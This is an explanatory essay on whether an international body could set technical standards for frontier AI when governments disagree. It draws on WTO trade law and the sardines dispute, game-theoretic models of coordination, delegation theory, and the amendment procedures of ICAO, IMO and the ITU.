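# Whether a supranational body can set technical AI standards when national governments disagree

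## What is a technical standard, and what makes a body supranational?

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

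Governments have made technical rules together since at least 1865, when a group of European states founded what is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) so that telegrams could cross their borders. Governments later set up similar bodies for aircraft, ships, food and banking. Few of these bodies can order a government to do anything. Most publish documents that governments can choose whether to adopt, but these documents still shape what factories make and what customs officers let in. Whether a similar body could do this for AI when its members disagree depends a good deal on the kind of authority it would hold, and people use both "standard" and "supranational" loosely.

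### Standards, regulations and conformity assessment

A technical standard is a written specification for a product, process or test. It is voluntary unless a law, treaty or contract makes it binding. One voluntary AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It lists what an organisation should have in place to manage its AI systems, such as a risk assessment and assigned responsibilities.

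A technical regulation can cover the same subjects as a technical standard, but it has the force of law. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to draw up technical documentation. Conformity assessment means checking whether a standard or regulation has been met. An auditor does this by reviewing a company's records and certifying that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, and a laboratory does it by testing a model against criteria someone else wrote.

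Standard-setting and verification are separate jobs, and one institution need not do both. The September Call lists the power to "set standards" separately from the power to "enable verification." Verification here means checking whether a party has kept a commitment, using evidence that party does not control.

Two definitions of a standard are in wide use, and they differ on whether a standard requires consensus. ISO and IEC's guide to standards vocabulary defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Consensus here means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance, so it is weaker than unanimity. The definition in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* that deals with product rules, does not require consensus. In *European Communities*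 (2002), a ruling on tinned fish, the WTO Appellate Body concluded that the negotiators had left the requirement out on purpose. A standards body can therefore outvote one of its members and still produce an international standard under trade law. The Appellate Body added that standards bodies remain free to require consensus in their own procedures.

"Frontier AI" is an awkward term for any of these documents to use, because the systems it covers change with each major release. A document can address this by setting a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability at which extra duties begin. The Call uses the term "frontier AI" but gives no thresholds.

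### From advice to decisions that bind

International bodies differ in how much a dissenting state can ignore. The least binding thing they issue is advice, which a government is free not to follow. An example is the brief on AI safety and the loss of human control that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence released in September 2026, as reported in WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

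A voluntary standard is more than advice because it is exact enough to comply with. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, adopted one for canned sardines in 1978. It covers hygiene, additives, labels, sampling and the grounds for rejecting a batch. Codex itself did not require governments to follow it.

A treaty can tie states to a standard but still let them depart from it lawfully. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, members must base their measures on international standards, but a member may depart from a standard if it wants more protection than the standard gives and has done a proper risk assessment. The procedure in the 1944 convention on civil aviation is lighter. A state that cannot comply with a standard notifies the aviation organisation of how its own rule differs. Such a difference is usually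 called a notified difference.

The strongest form of supranational authority is the power to bind a state without its consent. In most fields, the governments of the European Union can pass a regulation by qualified majority, and it applies even in countries that voted against it, without their parliaments having to act. The UN Security Council can also bind all UN members by the votes of a few, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

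Only this last kind of authority is supranational, and few of the bodies given that label have it. The ITU and Codex are intergovernmental, meaning states decide jointly and each is generally bound only by what it accepts. ISO's members are national standards institutes, some of them private, so it is not even intergovernmental. The WTO is a mixed case because it makes new rules by consensus, but a ruling in a dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The WTO still cannot strike down a national law. If the loser does nothing, the winner may get permission to retaliate with trade measures.

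The leaders who signed the Call asked for "an international institution" but did not say how much power it should have. The phrase could describe a body that publishes voluntary test methods or one that can halt the release of a model, and for a government, joining one would be a very different commitment from joining the other.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Bodies with little formal authority can still matter a great deal, because others give their documents legal effect. Most simply, a legislature can copy a standard into a statute or refer to it there. In the European Union, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and that is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

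Governments can use procurement to get companies to follow a standard. If a ministry refuses to buy any AI system whose maker lacks a certificate, a company that wants the contract will get one. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not cover the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, so a state has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Private contracts can also make a standard binding. If a bank's contract requires its software supplier to meet ISO/IEC 42001, a court can enforce that requirement, even though no public authority has ever ordered anyone to follow the standard.

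Article 2.4 of the same agreement, by contrast, applies to governments. When a WTO member decides it needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is close to completion, the member must use that standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. The exception is when the standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving the member's legitimate objectives. The article gives fundamental climatic or geographical factors and fundamental technological problems as examples, but other reasons can qualify. The agreement's list of legitimate objectives is also open-ended. It includes national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of human health or safety, animals and plants, and the environment.

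Governments have an incentive as well as a duty to follow international standards. A regulation that follows one and serves one of the named objectives is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, which makes it harder to challenge.

### The sardines dispute

Peru's canneries pack *Sardinops sagax*, a fish of the eastern Pacific. A 1989 European regulation allowed only *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold as preserved sardines. That species lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. The Codex standard covers 21 species. It reserves the name "sardines" on its own for *Sardina pilchardus* and allows the other 20 to be sold as "X sardines", where X is a country, a region, the species or its common name. A tin of "Peruvian sardines" was therefore correctly labelled under Codex but illegal in Europe. In March 2001 Peru took the matter to the WTO. The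 respondent was the European Communities rather than any single member state, because the regulation was theirs.

The Europeans argued that the Codex text did not count because nobody had shown that Codex adopted it by consensus, but this failed for the reason given above. They also argued that their regulation dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus* and so did not concern Peru's fish. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this too, comparing it to claiming that a law setting the driving age at 16 does not concern people under 16.

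The harder question was what it means to use a standard "as a basis for" a regulation. The European side proposed a loose test, a "rational relationship" between the two texts, and noted that its regulation contained the Codex rule on *Sardina pilchardus*. The tribunal required a much closer link. It declined to define that link in general, but held that a regulation cannot contradict the standard it is based on, and that a government may not adopt only the relevant parts it likes. The European regulation had left out the Codex rule on other countries' fish. The test still leaves some room for national variation, because the tribunal had held in an earlier case, on a similar phrase in the food safety agreement, that "based on" does not mean "conform to".

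The Europeans then relied on the exception, arguing that their consumers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, so the Codex labels would mislead them. The panel that first heard the case had required the Europeans to prove that the standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The appeal tribunal reversed this and required Peru, as the complainant, to prove that the standard was both effective and appropriate for Europe's aims. Peru still won, because the evidence did not establish that consumers in most member states associated the word only with that species, and buyers can tell from a country's name on the label that the fish is a different one.

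According to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a summary by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, WTO members adopted the ruling on 23 October 2002. The two sides twice agreed on a deadline for Europe to comply. On 25 July 2003 they announced a settlement, 28 months after the dispute over the name on the tin began.

A standard that Codex itself could not enforce thus forced one of the largest markets in the world to change course. By the same reasoning, an international AI standard might have legal consequences for the United States and China, both WTO members, even if one of them had opposed it. I would not rely very heavily on this analogy, though.

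The duty in Article 2.4 applies only when a government regulates, so it does not bind a state with no AI law. The agreement also covers products and the processes used to make them, but not services. A surgical robot is clearly a product, but access to a model sold over the internet is arguably a service.

If a government kept its own rules for frontier models on national security grounds, it would be pursuing an objective the agreement names as legitimate, and the complaining state would have to prove that the international standard achieved that objective. Peru's proof depended on what shoppers understand by a word. It would be far harder to prove that a test method protects a country against a dangerous model, and much of the evidence would be secret. Enforcement has also weakened. In December 2019 the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals, after the United States had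 blocked new appointments.

### Who writes AI standards now

Four bodies do much of the work of setting AI standards. By July 2025 a shared database held more than 700 AI standards and technical reports from them and others, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, had 48 participating members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Each member is a national standards body with one vote; the American one is a private institute and the Chinese one a state agency. The ITU is the only one of the four that gives the vote to governments as such. Its 194 member states hold the formal votes, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations contribute to the drafting. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with 500,000 members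 in 190 countries, and its drafts go to a vote of the individuals or companies that join each ballot. In Europe, more than 300 experts draft AI standards in a committee called CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, and national standards bodies then cast weighted votes on the result. Because the committee's membership is regional, its standards do not count as international under Article 2.4.

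## Why would governments that disagree delegate to a technical body?

The American and Chinese standards institutes both have a vote in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, although neither government signed the September Call. Rival governments can evidently share a technical committee, but whether they would delegate a dispute to one depends on the kind of dispute. Political scientists use two simple models from game theory to distinguish the main kinds.

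### Two kinds of disagreement

Suppose governments A and B require companies to report AI incidents on different forms, and companies in both countries would save money with a single form. Each government prefers its own form because its companies have already built their software around it. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's benefit and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

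| | B uses A's form | B uses B's form |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's form | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's form | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. If both settle on A's form, B would rather have had its own, but switching alone would reduce its benefit from 2 to 0. The agreement therefore holds without inspectors or penalties. Choosing the form is harder. The governments could toss a coin, which would give each an average benefit of 2.5, or B could accept A's form now and get its way on the next standard. Such trades are easier in a permanent committee with a long agenda than in a single negotiation.

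Now suppose companies in both countries are close to releasing much more capable models. Each government can make its companies spend months on safety tests first, or let them race.

| | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here, whatever B does, A does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. Game theory calls this kind of cooperation problem the prisoner's dilemma. A common standard for the tests would not reduce the incentive to skip them.

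Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, used this difference to explain international regimes, the rules and procedures by which states manage some shared matter. Stein accepted the realist picture of self-interested states with no authority above them, but argued that even such states will sometimes prefer to decide jointly, because deciding separately leaves them worse off. Once states agree on a rule, it is largely self-enforcing in a coordination problem, but in a cooperation problem they also have to define cheating and watch for it. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, called the conditions under which regimes matter on this view restrictive, because states acting separately must be failing to get something that all of them could have had.

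Cooperation becomes easier if the governments face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose B tests until it catches A racing, and then races in every later round. By cheating, A gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). A will keep testing if it values a benefit in the next round at least half as much as the same benefit now. If B needs two rounds to notice, A gets 4 twice before the losses start, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. An agreement can therefore fail only because detection is slow, and faster detection is the main thing a verification body could contribute. The calculation also assumes that B can still punish A later, which would not be true if one round of racing gave A a permanent lead.

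### When one government can do better alone

A state's outside option is what it can obtain without joining an agreement. In the first table, neither government gets anything on its own. Suppose instead that A's market is so large that most other countries will copy its form even without an agreement, and that going alone is worth 4 to A. A common form is worth at most 3 to A. Majority voting, a neutral chair or a committee of excellent engineers can only pick an outcome from the table, and A prefers going alone to all of those outcomes. A will therefore refuse to join, or will leave if it has already joined.

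A will agree only if the payoffs change. If both used A's form, B could give A 1.5 in return for agreeing, perhaps through a trade concession. A would then have 4.5 and B 0.5, and both would be better off than without a deal. But a common form is worth only 5 to the two of them together, so if going alone brought A more than 5, no concession would be large enough. B could also try to make going alone less attractive, for example by closing its market to A's products. A's decision depends on its own estimate of the payoffs, so a government that expects to win a race will turn down the same agreements whether or not it is right.

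Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found this sort of power in broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite imaging. States mostly disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Both common forms in the first table lie on it. Better information does little to settle such a dispute, because each side already knows what it wants. A strong state had to concede more when it needed the others. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even strong states had a reason to agree on rules for the spectrum. A state with satellites could photograph another's territory without its consent, and no comparable regime developed for satellite imaging.

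### What governments gain by delegating

Delegation goes further than agreement between governments. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines it as a conditional grant of authority that empowers an agent to act for a principal, who can take the authority back. Here the principals are governments and the agent is the technical body. *Delegation and pooling* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation from pooling, in which members decide jointly, for instance by majority vote. Governments would be pooling authority if they voted on which test to use for AI models, and delegating it if they let a secretariat choose the test.

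The most obvious reason to delegate is expertise. Few ministries could test a frontier model on their own, and one shared laboratory costs less than fifty national ones. A body that no single government runs may also get information that governments would not share with one another.

Delegation can also reduce bargaining. Suppose three governments are voting on drafts X, Y and Z. Even if each government ranks the drafts consistently, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Some majority will then always want to reopen the last decision. A secretariat that fixes the order of the votes can stop the cycle, though it also gains some influence over which draft wins.

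A government may also want to limit its own future choices. It can promise that its companies will always test their models, but others know it may be tempted to waive the tests when a rival gets ahead. The promise is easier to believe if an outside body decides whether a model has passed. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) adds a more self-interested reason, which is that politicians can let the outside body take the blame for an unpopular decision.

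Governments can gain these benefits without agreeing about everything, but disagreement makes delegation less likely. Hawkins and colleagues expect the chance of delegation to fall as governments' preferences move apart, and when a body's voting rules do not match the distribution of power among its members. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2024) reaches a similar result with a formal model. States want to coordinate their policies, but each would like the others to move towards its own preferred policy, so each exaggerates what it needs. Delegation strengthens the incentive to exaggerate. If preferences are far enough apart, states lose more from this signalling than they gain from coordinating, and they do better without the body.

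The record of actual treaties seems to point the other way. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used data from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. Delegation to an outside body was more common when the parties were more numerous and more varied. The two results are compatible, because her data cover only agreements that states concluded. Governments that sign a treaty despite their differences may well want an outside judge, while those that are further apart never sign one and so don't appear in the data.

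WTO members agreed in their food safety agreement to let others set standards for food safety and for animal and plant health, areas where Büthe (2008) expected states to be particularly hesitant to delegate. The members' right to depart from a standard made that commitment much easier to accept.

### Agents and trustees

An agent may do less work than its principals want or pursue its own aims, and Hawkins and colleagues call both slack. Governments try to prevent slack by limiting the agent's autonomy, meaning its room to act independently once their controls are in place. They can do this while still letting the agent choose its methods. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could decide which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council pressed them so hard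 for particular results.

Tight control suits a body that governments set up to save themselves work, but it defeats the purpose of one meant to make their promises believable. *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) argues that an agent who takes orders from a politician does not make that politician's promise more believable, so governments seeking credibility should deliberately choose someone with different priorities and then leave them alone. Majone calls such an agent a trustee. The usual example is an independent central bank, which a government sets up so that people will believe its promise of low inflation.

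Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, applied the idea to international courts. Governments choose trustees for their reputation, let them use their own professional judgment, and ask them to act on behalf of a third party. Threatening to dismiss trustees or cut their funding works poorly, because their standing depends on resisting such threats. Governments instead try to keep sensitive cases away from trustees or to win the argument in public. Alter also complains that principal-agent theory is almost impossible to refute. Scholars have used it to argue both that governments control the European Court of Justice, because its judges need reappointment, and that the court is independent, because changing its rules requires unanimity.

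Governments do not always follow Majone's advice. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation that gave powers to the European Commission. To his surprise, he found that legal constraints in general were associated more with delegation for credibility, where governments had most reason to leave the Commission alone, than with delegation for efficiency.

An ordinary agent is enough to set a common form for reporting AI incidents, because nobody gains by breaking the rule afterwards. A body that certifies whether each side has tested its models would have to be a trustee, because neither government would believe an inspector whom the other could dismiss. But a trustee can also rule against a government that helped create it, and few governments would find that easy to accept on a matter of national security.

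### How governments keep control

A government's first means of control is the mandate, which says what the body may do and can leave out whatever the government fears most. It can also use money, because a body that depends on annual contributions has to consider its largest contributors each time it publishes something. Governments can also influence who runs the body, or block appointments to it, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Many bodies give members a veto over particular decisions. Finally, a government can leave. *Sovereignty and Delegation* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 2008) recounts how the United Kingdom and Singapore left UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, after the United States did.

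Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe an agent's "zone of discretion" as the powers it has received minus the controls its principals can use against it. If governments add so many controls that this zone shrinks too far, they lose the expertise or credibility they delegated to get. According to *Informal organizations over time* (2024), states increasingly turn to informal international organisations, partly because the design of these bodies limits how much authority members can delegate to them.

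Disagreement among members can strengthen or weaken a body. If changing the mandate requires unanimity, divided members cannot restrict the body's powers, and its officials gain freedom. But one unhappy member can stop the body's work if its next budget or director also needs unanimous approval. The effect therefore depends largely on which decisions stand until members change them and which lapse unless every member renews them.

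### Rival predictions

Scholars disagree on whether technical cooperation can ease a political conflict or is limited by it. Functionalism is the optimistic view. David Mitrany argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that governments should build international bodies around particular tasks, such as running railways or shipping, and give each body only the powers its task needed. Governments could begin without trusting one another or settling any constitutional question, and the habit of working together would spread. Ernst Haas described how it could spread in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. Once six countries shared a market in coal and steel, differences in their transport charges began to distort it, which created pressure for common transport rules. Businesses and trade unions started to lobby the new institutions and acquired a stake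 in them. Haas called this spillover. By the same reasoning, governments that shared a test for dangerous AI capabilities would soon want shared laboratories to run it, and companies that relied on the results would defend the arrangement.

Functionalism predicts that when technical bodies do good work for decades, cooperation will spread beyond their own subject. The ITU fits this prediction poorly. Prussia and Austria both helped to found it in 1865 and were at war with each other 13 months later. One early war proves little, but after 160 years the union still deals mostly with telecommunications. A functionalist could reply that states copied the model, starting with a postal union in 1874. Haas himself later lost confidence in spillover and in 1975 called theories of regional integration obsolete.

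Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) argues that effective global governance of any issue depends on agreement among the great powers, meaning the governments of the largest markets, which were then the United States and the European Union. Drezner called this agreement "a necessary and sufficient condition" in a summary for Cato Unbound (2007). Whether the great powers agree depends on adjustment costs, meaning the cost to each of changing its existing rules. These costs were high on both sides for genetically modified crops, because farmers and biotechnology firms cannot easily move into another business. The two powers promoted rival rules in whichever international bodies favoured their position, and the rest of the world split between the two sets.

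Small states can still obstruct a universal organisation, but Drezner argues that large states then go elsewhere. When the ITU looked like a problem for internet governance, the United States and Europe turned to a private body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. A signed text also doesn't prove that governments agree. Kal Raustiala, responding to Drezner in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), used the term "sham standards", from Drezner's book, for rules so loose that they have no real effect.

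One clear case of effective rules that a great power opposed throughout would count against Drezner's theory, and so would rules that failed although all the great powers backed them. The sardines dispute looks like a case of effective rules that a great power opposed, since Peru made the European Communities change course. A defender could reasonably answer that Europe and the United States had already agreed to the WTO rules under which Peru sued. But great-power agreement is easy to find behind any success, so a fair test requires establishing what the great powers wanted before looking at the result. China's growth since 2007 means that an agreement now needs at least three parties, which by Drezner's logic makes it harder to reach.

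Mattli and Büthe (2003) argued in *Setting International Standards* that countries whose own standards systems fit the international one have the advantage in bodies such as ISO and IEC. A European country typically has one national standards body, which hears of a new project early, collects the views of its industry and takes a single position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American firms often hear of a project late and disagree in public.

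The best evidence for this view comes from a comparison in a later book, Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011). In accounting, the United States had a single dominant standard-setter while Europe was fragmented, and the Americans had the advantage. The same two economies faced each other in both fields, so market size alone cannot explain why the advantage changed sides. Evidence that countries with disorganised systems regularly got their way because of the size of their markets would count against the theory. The theory also doesn't address whether governments will want a common standard at all. It is therefore most useful for coordination problems, while Drezner's theory is more useful where a great power might refuse the agreement altogether.

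### Which AI standards are which

A shared vocabulary is about as close to pure coordination as AI standards get. ISO and IEC published one in 2022 as ISO/IEC 22989, and a government that prefers another definition of "AI agent" gains very little by being the only one to use it. Formats for incident reports and model documentation are similar, except that a company whose existing format becomes the international one saves money, while its competitors have to adapt. Governments will fight over these formats, and Mattli and Büthe's theory suggests that the best-prepared delegation will do well. A common form does not make companies report their worst incidents honestly, and a government may prefer that its own companies say little.

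The same test method can create a coordination problem or an incentive to be lenient, depending on how governments use the results. If the results only go into a report, governments mostly want to be able to compare them, though each would like a test on which its own companies look good. But if a law forbids the release of any model that fails, each government gains by letting its companies run the test in the easiest permitted way while others run it strictly.

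Limits on development, such as a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model or a halt at some capability threshold, are cooperation problems from the start. A technical body could define the ceiling precisely and specify how to measure it, but each government would still do better by exceeding it while the others complied. The governments would need a way to catch violations quickly and a penalty that outweighed the gain from a violation. Even then, a government that expected to win the race, and valued winning at more than the 3 it would get from mutual testing, would want no limit, however well drafted.

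## How do treaty organisations adopt standards that some members oppose?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the ITU update the technical rules for aircraft, ships and radio signals, respectively. All three can bring a new rule into effect without every member's agreement. They also give governments that oppose the rule some lawful way to depart from it, though doing so usually has drawbacks.

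### Aviation: a vote in the Council, then notified differences

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO says adoption usually takes about two years from the initial proposal. Article 37 of the convention lists the subjects the standards can cover, including pilot licences, airworthiness and accident investigation, as well as any other matter that concerns the safety, regularity or efficiency of air navigation. ICAO can therefore set standards for a new technology without amending the treaty.

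A standard usually starts as a proposal for solving a problem. States, ICAO's own bodies and outside organisations can all make one, according to *Making SARPs* by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers. The Air Navigation Commission has to approve the work before a panel of experts from governments and industry begins drafting. Governments nominate the commission's 19 members, but according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* they act independently and do not represent any state or region. The commission reviews the panel's draft, sends it to all states and to interested organisations for comment, and reviews it again in light of the replies. It then makes a recommendation to the ICAO Council, which decides.

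The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) consists of 36 states, elected every three years by the full membership of 193. Article 50 of the Chicago Convention (text on the legal database PacLII) requires the members to give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, those that contribute most to its facilities, and every major region. Under Article 90, the Council adopts an annex by a two-thirds vote, so 24 governments are enough. The Council then submits the annex to all members, and it takes effect within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of members register their disapproval. That majority is currently 97 governments, and a government that does not reply is in effect counted as approving.

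A government that unsuccessfully opposed a standard can still notify a difference under Article 38 if it finds the standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. It does not need permission, but it must give notice immediately, or within 60 days if the Council has amended an existing standard. The Council must then tell every other state about the difference.

A government that notifies a difference can keep its own rule, but other articles of the treaty allow other governments to refuse the licences and certificates issued under it. Article 33 requires states to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If a licensed pilot falls short of a condition in the standard, Article 39 requires the licence to list the shortfall, and Article 40 allows the pilot to fly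 internationally only with the permission of each state whose territory the flight enters.

Over the high seas, however, Article 12 applies the convention's own rules of the air, and states cannot notify differences from them. A two-thirds vote in the Council can therefore bind a state's civil aircraft there even if that state opposed the rule. This power is narrow, but it is supranational in the strict sense.

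### From a standard to an airline's routes

ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an aircraft. Under Article 54, its Council reports infractions of the convention to the member states. If the offending state does nothing within a reasonable time, the Council also reports the infraction to the Assembly, the meeting of all members. ICAO standards nevertheless affect airlines, and following a single standard is the easiest way to see how.

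Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft, requires every international airline to hold an air operator certificate from its own government. The government may issue the certificate only once the airline has shown that it has adequate organisation, training, maintenance and control of its flights. A government could formally comply with this standard by issuing certificates without properly assessing airlines, so someone also has to check the government's assessments.

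ICAO has run a mandatory programme of safety audits since 1999. Its auditors put several hundred standard questions to a state's aviation authority and ask for evidence. They check whether the law gives the authority the powers it needs, whether it employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether it follows up the faults they find. ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers as an "effective implementation" score for each state and each area of oversight. The world average was only close to 70 per cent in the mid-2020s, even though the great majority of states had accepted the standards behind the questions. The score measures a government's oversight, not the safety of any airline.

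ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a government lets an airline that does not meet the minimum requirements keep using its certificate, and this creates an immediate risk. It did so for Thailand after an audit in January 2015 found serious weaknesses in how the country certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. In June ICAO put a red flag next to Thailand's name on its public website. The Thai government set up a new aviation authority and made its international airlines reapply for their certificates, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

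The United States runs its own check alongside ICAO's. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It uses ICAO's standards, chiefly those on licensing, operations and airworthiness, and puts each country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country can apply for new routes in the normal way. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing American services but cannot add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under an American flight number. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015 and restored it to Category 1 only in April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO had withdrawn its flag.

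Unlike Thai airlines, which had little American business to lose, Mexican airlines had a great deal when the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, as travel was recovering from the pandemic. For more than two years they could not add routes to the United States, their largest foreign market, while American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its Category 1 rating in September 2023.

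Both programmes rate a government's oversight and leave that government to certify its own airlines. Certifying that a state's regulation meets an international standard is called jurisdictional certification, and some proposals for an AI body copy it. In aviation, much of the pressure to comply comes from a few governments that control access to valuable markets. The FAA decided the Mexican case alone, and Mexico could not have inflicted a comparable loss on the United States. The decision looked less arbitrary because the FAA was applying ICAO standards that Mexico had also accepted.

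### Shipping: silence counts as consent

IMO's main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), covers such things as construction, life-saving equipment and radio. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 the governments wrote a new convention that incorporated all six and changed the amendment procedure.

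Under the new procedure, tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. The change makes the most difference when governments are slow to respond rather than opposed. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties with fleets of equal size, and 90 accept an amendment, 5 oppose it, and 55 never answer. The amendment fails under the old rule, which requires 100 acceptances. With tacit acceptance it passes, because there are only 5 objections and blocking it would take more than 50.

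Article VIII of SOLAS sets out the steps, and acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951), a South African statute, reprints it in full. A government sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it at least six months before discussion. The Maritime Safety Committee then considers it, and every party to SOLAS may take part, including any that is not an IMO member. Adoption needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties in the room. The amendment then counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year that the committee chooses by the same majority. Two kinds of opposition can stop it before then:

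- objections from more than one-third of the parties, or
- objections from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage.

If neither happens, the amendment enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected. The quickest route therefore takes 18 months from when IMO sends out the text. IMO says the process normally takes 18 to 24 months. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted one set of amendments in May 2026 that will enter into force on 1 January 2028, according to LISCR's *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026), a briefing from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

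The thresholds vary slightly between treaties. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, has the same tonnage test as SOLAS, but objections from "not less than one-third" of the parties are enough to block an amendment to its technical annexes, as IMO's *Resolution MEPC.216(63)* shows for one set of amendments. If each treaty had 150 parties, MARPOL would require 50 objections and SOLAS 51. MARPOL's minimum waiting period is also shorter, at ten months.

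Tacit acceptance does not apply to changes to the SOLAS articles or to the first chapter of the annex, which deals with surveys and certificates. These changes still need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only those that accept. Governments kept this safeguard for the rules that determine their powers over one another's ships, though they gave it up for technical detail.

A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but other parties no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can instead accept the amendment and exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee has allowed it. Other parties must continue to recognise its certificates during that time.

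Losing recognition matters because ships depend on foreign ports. IMO cannot enforce its conventions, so that responsibility falls mainly to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. But port officials can inspect a foreign ship when they have clear grounds to think its condition does not match its certificate, and can keep it from sailing until it is safe. A shipowner whose flag state has opted out can expect more delays, and can move the ship to another register.

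The tonnage test gives a few registries a great deal of influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, although most of the owners live elsewhere. With one or two other large registries, they could stop an amendment that more than 150 governments supported. The practical case for the test is that an amendment most of the fleet ignored would achieve little. The test also gives shipowners an indirect veto, because registries earn their income from them.

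One pending amendment may show how this works. Governments currently pay a fee for position reports from the long-range ship-tracking system, which funds the system's data centres. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee approved changes to SOLAS that would give coastal states free basic reports for ships within 1,000 nautical miles of their coasts. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) reports that so many governments entered reservations that the amendments might fail the tonnage test. The formal vote is due in December 2026, according to Crew Mirror's *IMO Greenlights SOLAS Updates to Boost Ship Tracking and Safety* (2026). The dispute is about who pays for the data, and is much milder than IMO's disputes over emissions.

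IMO also audits its members. IMO (2026) announced in August that it had completed the first cycle since audits became compulsory in 2016, covering 168 member states (94 per cent). A second cycle begins in July 2027. IMO uses the findings mainly to decide which governments need technical help, and no national authority attaches consequences to them as the FAA does in aviation.

### Radio: a table, its footnotes and a register

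The ITU's Radio Regulations are a treaty that governments revise at a world radiocommunication conference, normally every three to four years. Each conference proposes the agenda for the next one, which gives engineers in the ITU's study groups several years to work out whether, for example, a new satellite service can share a band with existing radars. Regional groups of governments agree on common positions in advance. Each member state has one vote and a simple majority can decide, but delegates rarely vote. They usually keep negotiating until nobody objects strongly enough to hold up the conference.

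A government that still disagrees can enter a reservation when it signs the results. Much as at IMO, silence can count as consent. Under the ITU's constitution, a state is considered to have consented to a revision if it has not announced its decision within 36 months after the revision enters into force.

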